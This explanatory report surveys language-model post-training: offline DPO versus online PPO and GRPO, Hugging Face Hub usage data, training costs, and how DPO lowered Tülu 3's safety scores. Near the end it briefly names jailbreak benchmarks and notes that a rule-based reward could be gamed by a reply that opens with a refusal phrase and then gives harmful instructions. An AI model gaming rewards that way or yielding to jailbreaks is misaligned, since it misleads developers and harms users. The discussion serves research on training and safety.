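| IQuest-Q1, Oct 2026 | SFT → domain RL → MOPD | Teachers in the last stage | Online | *IQuest-Q1* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, Oct 2026 | SFT, RLVR, RLHF and MOPD | Checkers, preferences, teachers | Online | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |
| MiMo-V2.6, Oct 2026 | SFT → GRPO → MOPD2 | Tests, model graders, teachers | Online | *MiMo-V2.6* |
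| K2-Horizon, Nov 2026 | Includes RL experts with merged weights | — | Unclear | *K2-Horizon* |

The 26 recipes divide as follows.

| Year | Offline only | Mixed | Online only | Unclear or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2026 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

These counts are provisional. They omit Mistral's models, Google's Gemma family, and Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose training details Kimi (2026) left to a separate technical report. Many rows are also based on short summaries, which may omit a minor DPO stage. For instance, Lambert and Timbers remark that Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash's teachers with older recipes, some of which could have included offline tuning.

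The uncertainty matters most for 2025. If all four unclear recipes from that year included a DPO stage, mixed recipes would outnumber purely online ones by five to three. Under the same assumption for 2026, purely online recipes would still outnumber mixed ones by ten to three.

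## Which methods do small developers and community fine-tuners use?

Small developers mostly use supervised fine-tuning. Those who go on to preference tuning have often chosen DPO or a close variant, and since early 2025 some have also tried GRPO on small models. The evidence is patchier than for large developers, who usually publish reports on their models, because small developers may leave only an automatically generated model card. The best evidence comes from a few documented recipes, the software that fine-tuners use, and counts of models and downloads on the Hub, Hugging Face's website for hosting open models.

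### Who adapts open-weight models

In 2025 the Hub grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models, according to *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* by Hugging Face (2026). About half of the models have fewer than 200 total downloads. Many models on the Hub are derivatives, made by changing the weights of an existing model. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derivatives, and over 200,000 models carry a Qwen tag.

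Models published by individuals now draw about as many downloads as those published by companies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the Hub's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Companies' models drew 69% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025, while individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%. In 2025 volunteer communities had about 10%, universities 9% and non-profits 5%. These figures cover every kind of model on the Hub, including image generators and text classifiers.

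Much of the work by small developers and community fine-tuners involves no training on preferences. Some groups only repackage models, often by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Three such groups received over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Other people train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay frozen. This lets someone with a single graphics card adapt a model they could not retrain in full.

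### Recipes from Zephyr to OmniCoder

Zephyr-7B, which Hugging Face released in October 2023, set the pattern for many later projects. The team started from Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral, and ran SFT on about 200,000 conversations that ChatGPT had generated. It then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. No person compared answers for either stage. For each prompt, the team paired the best-rated answer with a random one of the other three, much as the Allen Institute later did for Tülu 3.

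Hugging Face kept an offline preference stage for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch and released in July 2025. After SFT, it used anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO. For ordinary answers, the preference pairs came from the Tülu 3 data. For reasoning, Qwen3 32B generated the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected ones. The Allen Institute later used the same two models for Olmo 3. This stage weakened SmolLM3's handling of long documents. The team recovered most of the loss by averaging the tuned weights with those of an earlier checkpoint.

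Nous Research, a small American company, used no preference tuning for Hermes 4, released in August 2025. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 for the two larger models and Qwen3 for the smallest, and trained them by SFT on about 5 million examples. Many of those examples came from rejection sampling, with programs instead of a reward model checking the answers. These programs only selected data before training, unlike in RLVR, where they check answers during training.

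The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre took another route with Apertus, released in September 2025 in versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also trained their base models themselves. After SFT they used quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), which can learn from fixed data as DPO does but needs a score for each answer instead of a pair. QRPO turns the score into a rank R between 0 and 1, the share of the reference model's own answers to that prompt that the answer beats. This solves the difficulty with Z(x) that DPO avoids by taking differences. Ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is the same known number for every prompt, and training can minimize

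$$\Big(R(x,y)-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2,\qquad Z=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$$

With β at 0.1, β log Z is about 0.77. An answer that beats 90% of the reference model's answers should then become about 3.7 times more likely, while one that beats half of them should become about 15 times less likely. DPO would only raise the first answer's likelihood relative to the second's. For Apertus, a reward model scored answers to ordinary prompts, and a language model scored answers on contested topics by applying a written charter.

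OmniCoder-9B, from March 2026, is closer to what most fine-tuners make. Its model card, which is included in the *training methods bootstrap* dataset of cards from the Hub, describes a coding agent built on Qwen3.5-9B and trained on 425,000 recorded agent sessions. The card's tags include SFT but no preference method.

Many projects are much smaller than any of these. NLP-Final-Project's *phi-2-dpo*, apparently a student exercise, applied DPO to a version of Microsoft's small Phi-2 model that the same account had already trained with SFT. joaHofmann's *Qwen2.5-0.5B-DPO* applied DPO to a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained as an assistant. The card for *grpo output* records a GRPO run on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. So small projects use online reinforcement learning as well as DPO, though three uploads are too few to show how common each is.

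### What the TRL library supports

All three of those runs used TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning), Hugging Face's free library for SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reported 3 million downloads a month in March 2026. Two other popular tools, Unsloth and Axolotl, build on TRL, so many of their users also run its code. Quentin Gallouédec (qgallouedec), a TRL maintainer, counted over 130,000 public models trained with it. That is roughly 6% of the Hub's models, and it includes models that only went through SFT.

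TRL implements more than 75 methods and divides them into stable and experimental ones. The maintainers promise not to break stable code without warning, but experimental code may change or be removed in any release. In March 2026, the stable methods were SFT, DPO, reward modelling, GRPO and RLOO, and the experimental ones included KTO, ORPO and PPO.

RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, is an online method much like GRPO. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt:

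$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

If four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, RLOO subtracts from each reward the average of the other three. The first answer's advantage is 1 minus one third, or about +0.67, and each wrong answer's is about −0.67. Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation. The two methods are so similar that large parts of their code in TRL match almost line for line.

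TRL's list of stable methods has since grown. Hugging Face's *TRL* page for version 1.11 announces that on-policy distillation from a teacher model is now stable, and it lists KTO in the main package. The library's documentation still marks PPO, ORPO and an online form of DPO as experimental. Hugging Face's *Community Tutorials* page for version 1.12 points readers to version 1.13.

These lists are indirect evidence of what people use. Hugging Face says it promotes methods to stable based on how much people use them relative to the work of maintaining them. DPO and GRPO evidently meet that standard, and PPO has not. But a less widely used method can qualify if its code is easy to maintain. Before KTO became stable, the maintainers spent several releases making its code more consistent with DPO's, so its promotion may be due as much to that work as to demand.

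The rival libraries cover different parts of the field. Hugging Face published the figures below in March 2026, and it also develops TRL, one of the libraries they include.

| Library | Offline preference methods | Online reinforcement learning | Downloads a month | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | DPO, KTO, ORPO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | 3.0 million | 17,800 |
| torchtune | DPO | PPO | 370,900 | 5,700 |
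| veRL | None | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | 101,600 | 20,200 |
| LLaMA-Factory | DPO, KTO, ORPO | PPO | 25,600 | 69,000 |
| OpenRLHF | DPO | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | 3,600 | 9,200 |

veRL is built for large runs. Its users have trained a model of 671 billion parameters with it, and Hugging Face rates the infrastructure it needs as "very high". TRL runs on a single graphics card. This fits the general picture, in which offline tuning has kept more of its place among small developers than among large ones, but the boundary is loose. Thunderous77's *grpo*, for instance, is an individual account's collection of models trained with veRL.

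The two popularity columns, downloads and the stars users give on the code-hosting site GitHub, rank the libraries differently. LLaMA-Factory has nearly four times as many stars as TRL but less than 1% of its downloads. People may install LLaMA-Factory directly from its source code, which the download count would miss. torchtune had gone 11 months without a release and still drew about 371,000 downloads a month, probably in part because automated systems kept downloading it. Neither column can rank the libraries by the number of models people train with them.

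Hugging Face has begun to collect better data. Its *Usage Stats Collection* page explains that TRL sends an anonymous message whenever someone sets up a trainer, the code that runs one method. The message includes the trainer's name, the model type and the hardware, but nothing about the dataset. Totals by trainer would give the first direct comparison of DPO with GRPO among small developers, but Hugging Face does not appear to have released them. The totals would also have gaps, since users can switch the messages off and TRL records customized trainers as "other". They would count training attempts, including failed ones, rather than finished models.

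### Tags on the Hub

Anyone who uploads a model to the Hugging Face Hub can tag it, and the Hub shows how many models carry each tag. A May 2024 page shows 2,044 models tagged "dpo", and an April 2025 page lists 91 tagged "GRPO".

The more than 20-fold difference between the DPO and GRPO counts is not a reliable measure of their relative popularity. TRL writes its tags in lower case, so the search for "GRPO" in capitals mostly found models whose owners had typed the tag by hand or used another tool. DPO had also been public for about a year when its models were counted, while GRPO had become widely known only about three months before its count, with DeepSeek-R1.

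TRL's tagging has changed over time, so a search for one form of a tag can miss models with the other. Hugging Face's release notes, *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer*, announce automatic tags such as "trl-dpo" for uploaded models, but a later upload, seed429's *trained*, has separate "trl" and "dpo" tags.

Copies inflate the counts by different amounts. Of the 30 models on the first page of results for "dpo", 8 have names that identify them as quantized versions. One model, CapybaraHermes, appears once in its original form and three times as a compressed copy. On the first page for "GRPO", 22 of the 30 names indicate compressed files, and one model, Bellatrix-Tiny-1B-R1, appears nine times. The results list trending models first, so these proportions may not hold on later pages, but the 91 "GRPO" entries clearly came from far fewer than 91 training runs.

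Hugging Face tags don't reliably show which method a model was trained with. An undated page, probably from mid-2024, lists 320 models that users had tagged "RLHF". One is Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-8x7B-DPO, whose name indicates that it was tuned offline with DPO. Another is PairRM, which compares answers and is used to preference-tune other models. The results for the "dpo" tag include a model with KTO in its name. Tags can also be missing. The model cards in *training methods bootstrap* include one for nexus-tools_sft17-kto2, whose name suggests SFT followed by KTO but which has no tag for either.

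Software that reads the cards instead of the tags also makes mistakes. The same dataset includes labels from a program that searches each card for training methods. With 94% confidence, the program labeled "Socratic method" as a training method in the description of a model meant to converse in character. It also labeled "F1 Macro", a metric for classifiers, and "SnowballTarget", a video game, as training methods. The SnowballTarget card does describe PPO training, but of an agent that plays the game.

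### Shares of downloads by training method

Longpre and colleagues had people read the documentation instead of relying on tags. They took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which gave 2,875 different models that together accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face's *State of Open Source* post attributes the same 49.6% to only 200 models, apparently by mistake.) Four trained annotators then recorded each model's architecture, data and training methods. An expert checked about a tenth of the labels and found at least 90% of them accurate in every category.

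A later version, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, gives these shares of downloads for each year, with 2025 running to August.

| Method recorded by the annotators | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 0.1% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
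| RLHF | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Merging of models | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The share for RLHF roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, but it is hard to tell whether that includes DPO. The annotators had an option called "Reinforcement learning from feedback" but none for DPO or offline preference tuning, and their instructions don't cover where to put it. One annotator could reasonably have filed a DPO model under reinforcement learning from feedback, another under instruction fine-tuning, and a third under "Other". The 4.1% therefore doesn't show how far DPO has replaced online RLHF. A model trained by RLVR would be similarly hard to classify, because its feedback comes from a program.

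Another instruction makes preference tuning look rarer than it is. For derivative models, the annotators recorded only what the latest developer had done. If people downloaded a chat model trained with RLHF 100 times and a quantized copy of it 300 times, the study would count RLHF in 25% of those downloads, although all 400 were of a model trained with RLHF.

The percentages are also shares of everything on the Hub, and only 20.3% of downloads in 2025 were of models that generate text. If every model labelled RLHF was a text generator, the label covered about a fifth of text-generator downloads. The median downloaded model had 406 million parameters, far fewer than most chat models.

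The shares also don't separate small developers from large ones. The sample favours popular models by design, and a few releases from large companies could account for much of the rise in RLHF. DeepSeek-R1 alone drew 2.8% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The study's map of how models derive from one another is more useful for understanding small developers, though it also covers only popular models. SFT was the most common change to an existing model, at 21% of downloads, followed by further pretraining at 16%. Reinforcement learning from feedback accounted for less than 0.5%.

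### Downloads, test runs and untuned copies

A download is weak evidence that anyone used a model. For the study, the Hub counted at most one download per user per model per day, which removes some repeated automatic requests. But software can still fetch a model every day without anyone reading its output. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads Meta's old OPT-125M model whenever its developers test their code. To limit the effect of these downloads, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads from a model's first year in their main analysis. They could not include models that their owners had deleted or made private before the data was collected.

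A copy of a model can also get more downloads than the original. The May 2024 "dpo" page lists 2,240 recent downloads for the original CapybaraHermes and 24,700 for one of its quantized copies. Ranking developers by downloads would therefore place the person who compressed the model above the team that tuned it.

A different weakness of counting uploads is that one person can produce hundreds. Researchers often save a model at several points during a run, or repeat the run with different settings, and upload every version. One entry in *training methods bootstrap* is a Qwen3 model saved at step 80 of a coding experiment, with the settings and random seed in its full name. The repository from seed429 instead keeps several checkpoints of a DPO run under one name, so the Hub counts them as a single model. Some of the automatic cards are barely informative. The one for nlpproj2026's *dpo_opt125m_hh*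 describes the model as a fine-tuned version of "None".

None of these measures include private use. Hugging Face believes that most deployments of TRL are private, and a company that tunes a model for its own customer service has little reason to upload it. Such companies may well use different methods from students and hobbyists, but we can't check this from public models.

The largest group is derivatives that nobody has tuned on preferences since the original developer released the model. The few dozen cards at the start of *training methods bootstrap* are not a random sample, but they show the variety. They include compressed copies, image-style adapters, robot controllers, a Persian question-answering model and a classifier for populist speech. Only one has a name that indicates preference tuning. If a compressed copy of a chat model declines to explain how to read a girlfriend's messages,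 the refusal comes from the original developer's training, whichever method that was. A model given further SFT on medical questions or code also starts with those refusals, but the new training may unintentionally weaken them.

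## Why did offline tuning spread, and why did large developers return to online training?

Offline tuning spread because it was far cheaper and easier to run than PPO, and its quality was only about one point lower on average in the main controlled comparison of 2024. Large developers returned to online training once programs could supply the reward for mathematics and code, because longer runs then kept improving the model's reasoning. Training for tone, helpfulness and refusals still depends on someone's judgement with either method.

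### What each method costs

PPO keeps four models in memory, while DPO and GRPO with a checker need at most two. GRPO can still use most of a large machine's memory, because a model in training takes several times as much memory as a frozen one. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) measured peak memory during GRPO's weight updates on eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB each. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 43 GB per GPU, and a 7-billion-parameter one needed 75 GB.

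Generating the answers usually takes longer than training on them. A model generates text one token at a time, while a training step can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that generation took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Their 13-billion-parameter model took 9 hours to train with DPO on about 60,000 preference pairs. PPO took roughly nine times as long, with three days on a 256-size pod of Google's TPUv3 chips plus about 10 hours for the reward model. The ratio is approximate because the team used pods of two sizes and did not state which one ran DPO.

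The team could speed up PPO with a small loss in quality. When the model answered 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, training time fell from 60 hours to 12 and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. The larger batches made the run slightly less online, because the model had already changed by the time it trained on the last answers in each batch.

Reasoning models widen the gap because their answers are so long. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a DPO job for the 32-billion-parameter version took at most 18 hours on 64 GPUs, or 1,152 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning took about five days, and the team later continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. That extension used 112,896 GPU-hours, nearly 100 times as many as the DPO job, and would cost about $226,000 at the team's price of $2 per GPU-hour. Twenty of the 28 machines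 only generated answers, and the eight that trained the model still spent 75% of their time waiting for those answers.

DPO also takes compute to tune, since developers must try several settings. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 9,326 H100 GPU-hours of training and evaluation for experiments on five Qwen3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The paper studied the settings themselves, so an ordinary project would try far fewer.

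PPO was harder to get working. Ivison and colleagues found that a second or third pass over the prompts didn't improve results and sometimes made training collapse. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects reported in its 2024 *RLHF roundup* that some prominent practitioners considered the open tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken. Small teams still have similar trouble with newer algorithms. In *StatLLaMA* (2026), a team building a language model for statistics tried GRPO with LoRA adapters, found it unstable and complex, and switched to DPO.

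### How much quality offline tuning gave up

According to Interconnects, people in the industry privately put PPO's advantage over DPO at well over 5%. Ivison and colleagues measured a much smaller advantage when they started both methods from the same model and gave them the same preference data, using five datasets in turn. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher overall and 1.2 points higher with UltraFeedback, the best of the datasets. The choice of data mattered more, as DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. A comparison by Xu and colleagues that year also favoured PPO.

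PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, which the team measured with tests of toxic text and of refusals, but the whole lead came from one dataset. That dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote for the better of two answers. Training on those votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO led by an average of 0.2 points. PPO therefore limited the damage from votes that favoured unsafe answers, but it had no general advantage on safety.

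PPO and DPO differ in several ways, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of fresh answers. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) came closer by using the IPO loss throughout and changing only whether the answers came from a fixed dataset or from the model in training. In the online runs, a preference model trained on that same dataset picked the better answer. The team compared models at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so neither method could win simply by moving further from it. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though the difference was smaller on harmlessness and on Chatbot Arena data. The team chose not to compare computing costs.

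The team tested several plausible explanations for the gap, but more varied data, better answers and larger models did not close it. Offline training improved when the fixed answers came from a model close to the starting one. Such answers are roughly what an online run trains on at first. Offline training also made models better at telling good answers from bad ones, but worse at writing good ones.

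By 2025 researchers could include GRPO and checkable rewards in such comparisons. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and varied how often the copy of the model that wrote the answers received the latest weights. One set of runs used mathematics problems scored by a checker, and a separate set used chat prompts scored by a learned reward model. In the results below, Math500 is a set of mathematics problems, and Arena-Hard uses GPT-4o to judge answers to difficult user requests.

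| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500, after maths training | Arena-Hard, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | — |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | — | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO gained only about half as much as online DPO on both tasks. It may do worse in ordinary use, because here its pairs came from the starting model's own answers, which Tang and colleagues had found to be the most helpful kind of data. In mathematics, a refresh every 100 updates was enough to match fully online training, and DPO did as well as GRPO, so the advantage came from reasonably fresh answers rather than GRPO's formula. Neither benchmark tests refusals.

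### Delta learning and the case for DPO before reinforcement learning

Offline tuning meanwhile became cheaper still. Large models had written the answers in Tülu 3's preference data, and GPT-4o had rated them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if it could already write something as good as the better one.

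In a small experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model normally used 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned that more headings were better and used far more than its examples did. When both answers in each pair had three headings, DPO barely changed the number.

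The main experiment applied this to general ability. The team took the prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data and used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one, without rating any of the answers. On 11 benchmarks, the two Qwen models averaged 57.5 and 45.8, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model averaged 57.2. DPO on the new pairs raised the Tülu model's average to 63.4, well above both Qwen models. DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0. Writing the new answers took about 6% of the computation used to produce the original data.

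Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simple linear classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its quality is the cosine of its angle with the correct direction. This is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses. Let α<sub>0</sub> be the student's quality, and α<sub>c</sub> and α<sub>r</sub> those of the teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels. With enough dimensions and a suitable length of training, the student very probably improves if

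$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,n>0$$

where n measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing mistakes. Suppose the student is at 0.7 and the teachers at 0.4 and 0.1. The first term is 0.3 × 0.51, or about 0.15, so the student improves unless n exceeds about 0.22. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated mistakes rarely line up, and n is usually close to zero. Both teachers can therefore be worse than the student, provided that one is better than the other.

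The method has limits. Training on pairs of answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and its 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made the Tülu model worse. During those runs the Tülu model became less likely to give either answer in a pair, and the team suspects that training was suppressing good behaviour. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was much weaker than the Tülu model, raised the average score by only 2.1 points.

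Model size is also a questionable guide to which response is safer. The rule of choosing the larger model's response matched GPT-4o's preferences on 80.5% of pairs, but those ratings didn't cover harmlessness. If the larger model explained how to read a girlfriend's messages and the smaller one declined, the rule would mark the instructions as chosen.

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute kept the idea of a quality gap but took the chosen answers from a model stronger than its own. Ettinger and colleagues report that more SFT on those answers lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter development model from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with much worse ones, raised it to 72.9. Geng and Lambert (2026) write in *Research in the Wild* that one SFT model could score lower than another but end up much better after DPO. The team therefore couldn't choose the best model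 at each stage separately, a difficulty the original research had not faced.

The reason for putting DPO before reinforcement learning comes from a test on the 7-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 steps of RLVR.

| Stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT → RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT → DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT → DPO → RLVR | 74.1 |

Each score comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise, but starting from a DPO model could plausibly help by giving reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce. GRPO learns nothing from a question that the model always gets wrong. When the team allowed up to 32 attempts at competition mathematics problems, the DPO model solved more of them at least once than the SFT model did. DPO's advantage also persisted on tests that reinforcement learning did not improve, such as the chat benchmark AlpacaEval.

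### Checkable rewards made longer training worthwhile

Experiments in 2024 gave developers little reason to spend heavily on online RLHF. Tang and colleagues found that in both online and offline training, quality first rose and then fell as the models began to exploit errors in what they had learned from the preference data. A better reward model improved overall performance only slightly. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the overall average rose from 62.2 to 62.8, although the score on grade-school mathematics rose from 53.0 to 58.0.

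When a program can check answers against a known solution, developers don't need a learned reward model or the human comparisons used to train it. Such a program also remains equally reliable on mathematics problems however much the model being trained changes, although weak tests in areas such as coding can still reward bad solutions. According to Hugging Face, this shift made generation during training central to the software again, after DPO had made it optional.

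Developers could then get better results by using more computation. Over 21 extra days of training, Olmo 3.1 Think's score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions that a program can verify, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Lambert points to OpenAI's chart for its o1 model, in which accuracy on competition mathematics rises steadily with training computation. DPO does not keep improving in this way. Ettinger and colleagues found that they had to stop it early to get the best model, and the gains from delta learning levelled off once the difference in quality between the paired responses was large enough.

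Lanchantin and colleagues found that online training also had a large advantage in chat, so checkable rewards don't explain all of its advantage. In their experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO with regular refreshes did about as well as GRPO, so it is unclear whether developers needed GRPO. The experiment did not cover models that write very long answers or use tools, for which the case for fully online methods may be stronger.

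### Tone, helpfulness and refusals

No checker can score a condolence letter or a reply to a request for relationship advice, but GRPO also works with a reward model, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) notes.

Training on one kind of reward does little for the other kind of task and can harm it. Lanchantin and colleagues found that training only on mathematics raised the score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 27.8 to 34.9, while training on chat raised it to 50.4. Training only on chat lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both raised the scores to 57.1 on Arena-Hard and 57.3 on Math500. Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar conflict between following exact instructions and writing a good reply. Reinforcement learning on checkable instructions alone lowered the chat score, and they avoided this by adding model-graded chat prompts.

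Refusals are even harder to reduce to a rule. A program could reward the phrase "I can't help with that" in reply to the question about a girlfriend's messages, but someone would first have to label that request as harmful and similar ones, such as how to recover messages from one's own phone, as harmless. The program would also reward a reply that opened with the phrase and then gave the instructions. After the move to RLVR, developers therefore had the same options for teaching refusals as before: example answers, preference pairs, reward models and written rubrics.

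### Can small teams still afford it?

In a November 2026 talk, Lambert argued that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires, much as pretraining had by early 2023. Longer tasks are one reason it requires so much. During one day of training at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at an instruction-following task took 2 minutes, while the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Long attempts also use more memory. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training grew from 5% to 55% of the combined computation of Anthropic and OpenAI, both closed developers, between early 2024 and late 2026. Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining still took most of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3.

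Small teams run GRPO for far less. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on one H100 GPU for SFT and DPO and on four for GRPO. The SFT run took an estimated 11.0 hours and the DPO run 32.6, which would cost about $22 and $65 at the Allen Institute's price. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated Olmo 3's later stages on the 7-billion-parameter model, using eight GPUs for DPO and then running 450 steps of GRPO.

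These runs show that the algorithm itself is affordable, which Lambert doesn't dispute, but they don't reproduce the pipeline behind a leading model. *WildTrace* used the Allen Institute's checkpoints, preference pairs and reinforcement learning prompts, so someone else had already paid for most of the work.

Better software is a stronger counterargument. The first reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 15 days. Ettinger and colleagues later got similar results in 6 days with newer infrastructure, which let the machines keep generating while the weights changed. Such savings let more teams use last year's recipes, but they don't help much if the leading developers have moved on to tasks that take an hour per attempt. Lambert's claim therefore holds for the frontier, while the cost of any fixed recipe is probably falling. Lambert calls the problem solvable,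 given a lot of funding and commitment.

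## What happened to refusals when open models were tuned with DPO?

Where outsiders can measure the change, open models refused harmful requests less reliably after DPO, but became more capable overall and more willing to answer harmless requests. The Allen Institute's own safety scores for Tülu 3 fell after DPO at all three model sizes. Outside researchers later found a similar drop in Olmo 3 and linked part of it to preference pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The size of the change varied widely between models, and some failures appeared only with certain kinds of request.

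### Why the Tülu and Olmo models can answer this

To measure the effect of a training stage, researchers need the model from before and after it. They also need the training data to trace the cause, and a recipe for repeating the stage with altered data to test their explanation. The Allen Institute (Ai2) publishes all of these for its Tülu and Olmo models. In a September post about work that used them, Ai2 (2026) quotes researcher Leon Bergen, who says the team could change one component and measure the effect against the official checkpoints without guessing which part of the pipeline was responsible.

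If a closed model answers a request it should have refused, users can't tell whether SFT, preference tuning or a later stage is responsible, because they see only the finished model. Most open-weight models have much the same problem, because their developers release the final weights without the SFT checkpoint or the preference pairs. When Tülu 3 came out in November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that none of the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data.

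Even with full access, comparing checkpoints measures the combined effect of the algorithm and its data. A fall in refusals after the DPO stage doesn't show that the DPO loss weakens refusals, since training on the same pairs with another method might have had the same effect.

### Tülu 3's safety scores, stage by stage

The Tülu 3 safety score is the average score on six benchmarks. Several of them use jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The model answers each prompt once, always choosing the most likely next token, and a classifier called WildGuard labels the answer as a refusal or not.

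| Benchmark | Prompts | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime, weapons and harassment | Refusing |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 harmful requests inside known jailbreak templates | Refusing |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts built with 13 jailbreak methods | Refusing |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 items | Refusing the unsafe requests |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, all worded like jailbreaks | Refusing the harmful ones and answering the rest |
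| XSTest | 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar vocabulary | Refusing the unsafe ones and answering the rest |

The last two benchmarks also test for over-refusal, so a model that answers more harmful requests can recover the lost points by answering more harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 190 of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts and answers 210 of the 250 safe ones. Its accuracy is 400 out of 450, or 88.9%. If after further training it refuses 170 unsafe prompts and answers 240 safe ones, its accuracy rises to 91.1%, even though it now answers 30 unsafe prompts, up from 10.

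The scores after each stage were as follows.

| Model | Score | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| | All benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Safety | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| | All benchmarks | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| | All benchmarks | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO lowered the safety score by 5.9 points in the smallest model, 5.4 in the middle one and 2.2 in the largest. RLVR then lowered it slightly more in the two smaller models and recovered about half the loss in the largest. The overall average still rose after DPO because safety is only one part of it. For the 8-billion-parameter model, safety is one of 12 equally weighted scores, so its decline lowered the average by about 0.5 points. AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, rose from 12.4 to 33.5 in the same stage, which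 raised the average by about 1.8 points.

The scores fell from a high starting point. About 111,000 of the SFT prompts, or 12%, concerned safety or requests that a model should decline for other reasons. The finished 8-billion-parameter model still scored 85.5, compared with 75.2 for Meta's assistant built on the same base model. On this measure, DPO weakened Tülu 3's refusals relative to SFT, but they remained stronger than those of most of its rivals.

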